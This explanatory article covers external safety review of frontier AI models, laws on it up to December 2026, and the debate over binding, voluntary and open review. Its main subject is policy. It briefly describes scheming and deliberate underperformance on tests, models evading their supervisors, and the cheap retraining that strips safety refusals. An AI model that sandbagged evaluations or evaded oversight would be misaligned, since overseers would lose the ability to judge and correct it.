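# How AI Developers Avoid External Safety Review

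## What external safety review is and how a model can miss it

External safety review is the testing or auditing of an AI model, or of its developer's safety work, by people the developer neither employs nor directs. It applies mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which are trained by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Reviewers look for abilities and tendencies that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or working around the people supervising the model. Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for this work in 2023, and since August 2026 the European Union has been able to demand access to models and fine their makers. In the United States and Britain, review before release still depends largely on the developer's consent.

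A model can miss external safety review because its developer declines the test, uses the model only inside the company, publishes it for anyone to download, operates where the rules do not apply, backs a federal law that overrides stricter state ones, or launches before the testers have had time to finish. Most of these choices are lawful, and many are made for reasons unrelated to review. A company may keep a model in-house because it thinks the model is too dangerous to sell, or publish one because it believes in open research. A lack of outside testing is therefore weak evidence that a developer meant to avoid it.

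### Who reviews models, and for what

The main public reviewer in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works under voluntary agreements with developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and continue on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says CAISI focuses on risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.

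Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests models that developers choose to share. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document through which companies can show that they comply with EU law. In a statement accompanying its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, the experts who led the chapter's drafting urged the EU to copy UK AISI's recruitment methods and noted that the institute has no regulation to enforce.

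Private evaluators work alongside the government bodies. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length and difficulty of tasks a model can finish without human help, a rough guide to how much trouble it could cause if it acted on its own. Apollo Research, based in London, tests for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal while hiding it from the people in charge, perhaps by deliberately doing badly on a test. Neither organisation can compel a developer to do anything.

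A typical evaluation starts from a specific harm, such as a break-in to a hospital's network. The evaluators cannot let a model attack a real hospital, so they build substitute tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network with known weaknesses. They then give the model tools, instructions and repeated attempts. This step, called elicitation, matters because a poor score may only mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough. They often want to know both what the model can do with its safeguards off and how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards when they are on. NIST reports that developers frequently supply CAISI with versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. The findings go to the developer, which may publish some of them in the model's system card, a document that reports its safety tests.

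In an audit, by contrast, the auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, which is its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model fails. The auditor may never run the model. A company could pass an audit by fully following a weak framework.

Developers do much of their own testing, and in some respects they are better placed to do it than outsiders. They know how they built the model, can start months before release, and have far more computing power than any outside group. Outsiders are useful mainly because they have no stake in the launch date. They may also compare several companies' models on the same tasks, and government testers can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a company lacks. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings. But evaluators are less independent when they need the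 developer's goodwill to get access to the model. If the developer hires a contractor to attack its model and directs the work, that is the developer's own testing, however skilled the contractor is.

### The five parts of a review

A review can be divided into five parts: trigger, reach, access, time and authority. A failure in just one of them can leave a model unreviewed.

The trigger determines which models come under review and when. Laws tend to select models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Models usually come under review at release. Reach is the set of places and companies that a review covers. EU rules, for example, apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this includes providing the model as a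 download, through a cloud service or inside an app.

Access is what the reviewer gets to see. A reviewer who can use only the public chat window will learn little more than a paying customer could. The EU's Safety & Security Chapter therefore calls for giving evaluators, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, the numerical activity inside its network and the results of past tests. It also bars developers from storing or analysing the evaluators' test runs without express permission. This seems sensible, since a company that saw the questions could train its model on them.

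Evaluators need time to adapt their tasks to a new model, find bugs, run the tasks and read the results. A rushed team is more likely to underestimate what the model can do. The EU chapter gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods.

Reviewers differ in their authority to act on a bad result. CAISI's agreements support what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that receives an alarming report may fix the problem or release the model anyway. A regulator with the power to order a model off the market has much more influence over that decision, even if it never uses that power.

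Each way of missing review turns on at least one of these parts:

- A model that stays inside the company never sets off a trigger tied to public release.
- Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, strangers hold copies that no regulator can call back, so the model outlasts the reviewer's authority.
- A company that moves its operations, or keeps a model out of one market, can put itself beyond the reach of that market's rules.
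- Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can abolish the rule itself.
- A hurried launch takes away the time that evaluators need to find anything.
- Declining is possible wherever the reviewer has no authority to insist.

Reviewers can also lack adequate access to the model. This is less visible, because a developer can agree to a review and then give them an early or heavily filtered version.

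To withstand all this, a review would have to be what the French sociologist Michel Callon called an "obligatory passage point". In a 1986 study of scallop fishing in the Bay of Saint-Brieuc, in Brittany, Callon followed three researchers who wanted to try out a Japanese method of cultivating scallops. They persuaded the fishermen's representatives that a lasting livelihood depended on the research programme, and persuaded their scientific colleagues that new knowledge depended on it. Both groups cooperated for a time, but then fishermen dredged up the protected scallops for a quick catch, because they could make money without the programme. A step is obligatory only if the parties cannot reach their goals without it. An AI developer wants revenue, investment and faster research, and it can pursue some of these without passing a test that is required only before public release in one market.

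### What the law requires as of December 2026

A gate is a point, set by law or by a company's promise, at which someone is supposed to review a model before it goes further. The laws that matter most for frontier models are the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The United States has no equivalent federal law, and a June 2026 executive order on early government access makes participation voluntary for developers.

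The EU comes closest to requiring outside testing, though only indirectly. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is this capable, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below that threshold. According to the Commission's FAQ, the provider, meaning the company that places the model on the market under its own name, must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to expose weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. None of these duties requires the provider to involve outsiders.

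That obligation comes from the Code of Practice. A company that signs the Safety & Security Chapter commits to having qualified independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test the model as part of a full risk assessment that it must complete before the model goes on the market. One of two exceptions lets a signatory skip outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher, within a negligible margin, on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. This reasonably exempts many smaller versions of an existing flagship model, but it should not exempt a model that is clearly more capable than anything before it.

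The other exception applies when the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. How often companies could rely on this exception depends on how many evaluators exist, and there are few. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the EU unit that oversees these models as small and the pool of independent evaluators able to assess them as "thinner still". In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission committed to taking into account during enforcement that the field of external evaluators is still developing.

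Even when outside evaluators test a model, they cannot veto its release. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A company that does not sign the code can try to show that it meets its duties by other adequate means, and the Commission judges whether it has. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

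The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may also evaluate a model itself after consulting the board of member states, but developers do not have to wait for this evaluation before releasing a model. The AI Office has said that it prefers to begin with technical discussions, but it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents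 (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires some AI developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure. Its fuller duties apply to "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they approach using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

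SB 53 affects outside testing only indirectly. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so if the framework promises outside tests, the state's attorney general can enforce that promise. This also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. The penalty is small compared with the European one, which at 3 per cent of turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover.

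California has twice come close to requiring more. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2026, to check their compliance with the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* presented SB 53 as the follow-up. According to a California Assembly analysis, a July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law contains no such requirement. Both proposals concerned audits of the company, which might not have included outside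 testing of the model.

New York has followed California closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and negotiated amendments to it on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Negotiators removed that ban, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The amended law, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and nearly the same disclosure duties, including the statement on how far third-party evaluators were involved.

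New York's law differs from California's mostly in enforcement and administration. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours rather than the 15 days California allows, and a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules on reporting and publication. The law applies to any covered model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, but it does not require anyone outside the company to test the model.

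### Which models cross the line

Because all three laws rely on training compute, a developer can usually work out in advance which of them will apply. For a standard large language model the Commission's guidelines give a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and about four more are used to calculate how to correct the parameters.

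Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a quarter of the 10^26 threshold that California and New York use. The developer would have to give the Commission a full risk assessment, but these laws would not require it to give either state anything. To exceed the state threshold with the same data, the model would need more than 830 billion parameters.

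The guidelines also allow a developer to calculate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Using the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100, a common chip, at half its peak speed, the example would take about 13.5 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for eight weeks. The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer judges it accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. Even 30 per cent less than 2.4 × 10^25 is about 1.7 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold.

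A developer whose model crosses the EU threshold, or who learns that it will, has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer may argue at the same time that the model is not among the most capable and should be exempt from the extra duties. More companies are likely to try this as training grows cheaper. The chairs of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, and they warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. If the aim is to miss nothing, a threshold that is too low is safer than one that is too high, but it also makes a small office and a small pool of evaluators spend time on models that hardly need their attention.

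Compute can also understate a model's ability. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. The guidelines do not count the compute that went into the large "parent" model, although they do count compute used to generate private training data. A distilled model could therefore have much of its parent's ability but fall below 10^25 FLOP, and it would then face the extra duties only if the Commission designated it.

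Only California and New York set a revenue threshold. A young company that trains a trillion-parameter model on the same 20 trillion tokens would use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over every compute threshold. But if the company and its affiliates took in less than $500 million the year before, the two states require little more than a short notice with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The company need not publish a safety framework, a risk assessment or anything about outside evaluators. The EU's rules would apply whatever the company's revenue, though the EU allows smaller firms simpler ways to comply.

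Companies constantly adapt models that others have built, and these modified models can also miss review. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes responsible for it as its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 200-billion-parameter model, that means more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company over the limit takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model, including notification. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present. The two state laws count a company as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP on a model, so a company that lightly alters another's model appears to have no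 duties under those laws either. Yet retraining a model to drop its safety refusals can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to build it, far below any of these limits.

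## Three views of whether review should be avoidable

People who work on AI policy disagree about whether developers should be free to skip review, and therefore about whether these gaps matter. Some want a law that no developer of a frontier model can avoid. Others want testing to stay voluntary, national and quick, with the law punishing people who do harm. Still others think that publishing a model lets far more people inspect it than any official review would.

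These camps overlap. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked Congress for binding rules, but leaders of both also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, argues for both voluntary testing and open models.

### Binding review

The economic argument for binding review is that a developer keeps the profit from an early launch, while strangers bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. Let c be the cost of outside testing (mostly from delay), H the damage a disaster would do, and Δp the amount by which testing lowers the probability of that disaster. Testing is worthwhile for society when

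c < Δp × H

But a company cannot lose more than it has. If it would go bankrupt after losing some smaller amount, A, testing pays for the company only when c < Δp × A. Suppose a month of testing costs $200 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. If the developer would go bankrupt after losing $15 billion, the testing is worth $1 billion to society but only $150 million to the developer, which would lose money by agreeing to it.

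Competition makes the problem worse, because part of the $200 million is business lost to rivals who don't wait. If that part is $120 million, a law that made every company wait would cut the developer's cost to $80 million, and testing would then be worth the cost. A company can therefore sincerely want a law requiring testing that it would not do alone. Anthropic's chief executive warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

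A promise does not solve this problem, because a company can drop it when it becomes expensive. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said that voluntary commitments from industry are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public. Twenty organisations, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Consumer Reports, made a similar complaint in a September 2026 letter to the Senate, available from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). They wrote that the latest commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted the government to set enforceable standards, independent auditors to examine models, and states to remain free to go further. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit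 that has long warned of human extinction from AI, both signed as individuals.

Some company leaders came to this position late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had previously asked only for disclosure because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take. An early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He changed his mind largely because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he thinks proved the danger to cybersecurity. He now wants the government to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The testers could be a public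 agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

OpenAI has asked for something similar. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company's September request included independent assessment and evaluation gates before deployment. By July, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026) found in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but disagreed about Washington's role in it.

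Many supporters of binding review think a check at release comes too late. If a model can attack computer systems or help build its successor, it can do damage while only the company's staff are using it. The letter's signatories asked for models to be examined more before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, who would help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. His November 2026 legislative plan adds limits on using one model to develop the next. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders have also moved toward earlier checks. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026),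 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold of intelligence.

A few politicians would go much further. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. Under such a ban, some models would be illegal regardless of their test results.

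Opponents' most damaging charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups. It is plausible that a rule meant to restrain the biggest developers could end up protecting them. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue can easily absorb it, but a startup with $30 million in revenue may have to close or sell itself to a larger rival.

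Anthropic proposes exempting small companies. Quartz (2026) reported that its June proposal covers only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Sacks objected to a later draft bill, writing in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The leading models now use roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. As with the EU's identical threshold, more companies would cross it over time, but a revenue or spending condition would exclude most startups, so Sacks's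 objection is much stronger against a bill without such a condition.

People who favour regulation also warn of capture, but their concern is that the companies will write rules that are too weak. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that an unregulated race is dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Exempting startups does not address this problem. The letter's signatories would address it by having the government set the standards instead of the companies.

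*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks has also asked why companies that want to slow down need Washington's permission. A company doesn't need permission to slow down alone, and Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for a law. But a company that delays alone loses customers to those that don't. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. These points answer Sacks's question well when it comes to delay, but they are a weaker excuse for refusing to let outsiders run tests that would not hold up a launch.

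Binding review also needs a competent reviewer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers launch anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. It concluded that this requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to evaluate their models. Without the deadline, however, a short-staffed agency could hold up a safe model indefinitely. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need. Anthropic proposes that an agency reassess at least once a year which developers the rules cover, with procedural and judicial safeguards against overbroad discretion.

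### Voluntary national review

The Trump administration has made voluntary review its policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says that the June 2026 executive order on early government access does not authorise any mandatory licence or "pre-clearance" for developing or releasing a model. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computer systems or steal data. The administration also wants a national approach and complains that varying state laws create an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

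On this view, the law should hold people responsible after they use AI to cause harm. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has summarized this as regulating the use of AI, not its development. A prosecutor has to prove what a defendant did with a model, and courts know how to judge that, whereas a licensing agency has to predict what millions of people might do with it. The agency will also be tempted to refuse whenever it is unsure, because the public notices a disaster the agency allowed but not a medicine that arrived a year late.

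*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the legal economist Steven Shavell, explains when each approach works better. Liability works better when the company knows more about its risks than the regulator does, and it usually costs less to run because courts get involved only after an accident. Regulation works better when the company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than any agency does, but a large enough disaster could bankrupt them, and victims might never learn which model an attacker used. Shavell's framework therefore favours liability for ordinary harms from AI and some form of advance regulation for catastrophic ones.

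Supporters of voluntary review consider delay a serious problem. Under the June order, developers can give the government access up to 30 days before public release. According to Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026), in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, an earlier draft reportedly contemplated 90 days, but the administration withdrew it after Sacks urged the president to reconsider. If a company replaces its best model every six months, a 90-day wait would take up half of each model's time as the company's best. Sacks has mocked Amodei's proposals as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices many Americans associate with long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

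China is the main reason Sacks worries about delay. In an interview with the radio host Hugh Hewitt, he argued that a country that falls behind in a technology race struggles to catch up. Those with the largest ecosystems tend to win, he said, because developers who build on one platform become locked into it. If American models arrive late, programmers elsewhere may build on Chinese ones and may not switch even if American models later improve.

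How much this matters depends on what the review delays. If it delays only public release, the company can keep using the new model to build the next one, so a 30-day review makes every model 30 days late, however many models follow. If the company also has to stop using the model internally until the review ends, the delays add up, reaching 150 days after five generations of models. The argument about China is therefore much stronger against requiring review during development than against requiring it before release, but supporters of binding review increasingly want it during development.

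Another objection is that mandatory review could restrict free speech. According to Daily and colleagues, the White House denied in a social media post that it was conducting oversight of AI models, which it said "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". American courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people ask permission before they publish. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is less clear whether that protection extends to model weights. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so a court might treat them more like a machine than like speech. A rule that required testing only for help with weapons would also be easier to defend than one that examined a model's political opinions.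 Amodei has proposed limiting the government's power to four risks, with protections against political favouritism.

Investors fear that strict rules would drive money abroad. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) quoted the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya as warning that investment in the United States could "go off of a cliff". Sacks doubts that the danger justifies the cost. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that he told the network in June there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe and compared the mood to a moral panic. But he said he was open to evidence and accepted that some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, raise serious cybersecurity concerns. He and Amodei therefore seem to disagree partly about how much evidence is needed before passing a law.

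Voluntary review is weak because the developer with the most to hide can decline it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, broadly supported the aims of the June order but said he would make reporting and monitoring mandatory. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

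The administration replied with the White House accord of 29 September, signed by leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check the controls, and report all of this to an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

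The accord covers training, which most laws don't, and the six companies could start at once. But its outside check could be an audit of the company's controls that doesn't test the model. The accord also creates no legal duty, so a company that leaves it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. That may be enough to keep a company that sells to the government in the accord, but probably not one that is short of money and about to lose its lead.

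Supporters of voluntary review have interests of their own. The Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises federal appointees, says that Sacks had hundreds of conflicting investments in cryptocurrency and AI companies while he worked at the White House. He resigned that post in March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, where 12 of the 13 members are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. These interests do not refute the argument for voluntary review, any more than Anthropic's lead over its rivals refutes the argument for a law. They are a reason to examine what each proposal would do rather than trust either side's account of its motives.

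### Open publication

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test the model without the developer's permission. A researcher with a copy can run any test she likes, study the activity inside the network and retrain the model to see what it can do when it doesn't refuse. A sceptic can repeat her work on an identical copy. An outsider who uses a closed model over the internet can do much less, and the developer can change the model or close the account halfway through the study.

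Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), when Meta was the leading American publisher of open-weight models. He compared them to open-source software, which he said had proved more secure because many people could examine it. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also favours open weights. It argues that academic research often depends on access to them and that startups can use open models without relying on a single supplier.

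Supporters of openness also object that requiring approval to release powerful models would let a few companies and agencies decide who gets to use the technology and on what terms. Sacks has argued that open-source models limit monopoly and are therefore "a major check against doomer fears", in the words of Fortune (2025). In August 2026 he told the *All-In* podcast that proposals for an industry standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, were a "Trojan horse". He expects voluntary standards and tests to become mandatory and then to disadvantage open models. Such rules do pose a particular problem for open developers, because once they have published a model's weights they cannot promise to monitor users or withdraw the model if something goes wrong, as a company that runs its model on its own servers can.

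The most developed version of this position is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They contrast nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands, with resilience, which tries to limit the damage when harm occurs. Nonproliferation policies include licences for powerful models and bans on open weights. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such policies to fail as more people can afford to build a given capability. They also think these policies make society more fragile, because if everyone depends on a handful of closed models, a single flaw can affect everyone, and few people outside the companies that build them know enough to respond.

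Resilience means putting defences where the harm would happen. For example, defenders can counter AI-assisted cyberattacks by using the same models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders to guard against biological weapons. These defences work whether an attacker used an open model, a stolen one or none at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor also question how much any test of a model can reveal. In an earlier essay, *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they noted that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the harm depends on who receives the email and why. This is a fair criticism of tests that look for misuse in a model's answers, but it applies less to tests of whether a model evades its supervisors, because evasion is the model's own behavior.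 They still supported outside testing, arguing in the same essay that third parties should lead the search for dangerous abilities, mainly to give society early warning.

The comparison with open-source software has two weaknesses. First, programmers can often find faults in source code by reading it, but nobody can yet find most of a model's faults by looking at its weights, so releasing the weights helps only if some of the people who get them run good tests, which are often expensive. Even readable code can go unexamined. The Heartbleed bug, which exposed passwords and encryption keys on a large share of the world's websites, was in public code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Second, and more importantly, this kind of inspection begins only after release, when it is too late to act on the worst findings. Software maintainers can fix a bug and ask users to update,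 but if researchers find that an open-weight model can help make a pathogen, the people most interested in that ability will keep the old version.

Supporters of openness reply that a model's risk should be judged against what an attacker could do without it. If a search engine, a closed model with weak safeguards or a rival's open model offers the same help, withholding one more set of weights protects nobody and greatly hinders researchers. This argument is strong for a model that only matches what is already available, but it does not cover the first model to gain a dangerous ability, because nothing comparable exists yet. Zuckerberg himself became more cautious, writing in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source.

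One compromise would be to have outsiders test a model privately before the developer publishes it, and then let everyone else test it afterward. Many supporters of openness could accept this as a voluntary practice. Their disagreement with supporters of binding review is about who should be able to stop publication if the early tests go badly.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much freedom to give up for protection against an unlikely catastrophe. But much of it turns on six questions of fact:

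- **Does voluntary review work?** If developers nearly always let evaluators in, give them enough access and fix what they find, a law would add cost and little safety. The case for compulsion grows if developers withdraw when testing becomes inconvenient, or if the least careful ones never take part.
- **When does the danger begin?** A gate at release is enough if a model can do serious harm only once the public can use it. If models can cause serious harm during training or inside the company, release is too late, and open publication is later still.
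- **What does publishing weights do?** The answer depends on whether independent researchers find important problems that official testers miss, and on how much attackers gain that they could not get elsewhere.
- **Do developers move?** Opponents of strict rules often warn that companies will leave or withhold their products. If they rarely do, one large market can set rules for much of the world.
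- **What does preemption remove?** A federal law that replaced a state's testing requirement with a weaker one would reduce review, whereas one that replaced only conflicting paperwork might cost nothing in safety. Anthropic, though it wants a federal law, says Congress should override state law only with a regime at least as strong as its own proposal.
- **Does competition cut testing?** The economic case for a binding rule assumes that rivalry pushes companies to test less than they otherwise would. A company's reputation could push the other way if customers avoid models that have not had outside tests.

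## Does review work if developers can decline it?

No federal law requires an American developer to let the government test a model before release. Yet in June 2026 a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to take two of its models offline worldwide, and by July officials were reportedly deciding which companies could use the newest ones. Voluntary review has therefore had more force than its legal basis suggests, but that force depends on officials' discretion. The government also publishes so little that outsiders cannot tell how often developers refuse testing, what the testers find, or how often developers change a launch because of the findings.

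### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to design a review process with developers. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has four steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's skill at hacking and other cyber tasks, and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
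2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decides after consulting officials such as the national cyber director.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
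4. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners who get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The section ends with the clause that rules out using it to create a mandatory licence or preclearance.

The order counts the 30 days back from a restricted release, in which only chosen outside partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as the period before public release. The earlier date makes the review more useful, because a partner's employee could misuse the model, or a spy could steal it, weeks before the public can buy it.

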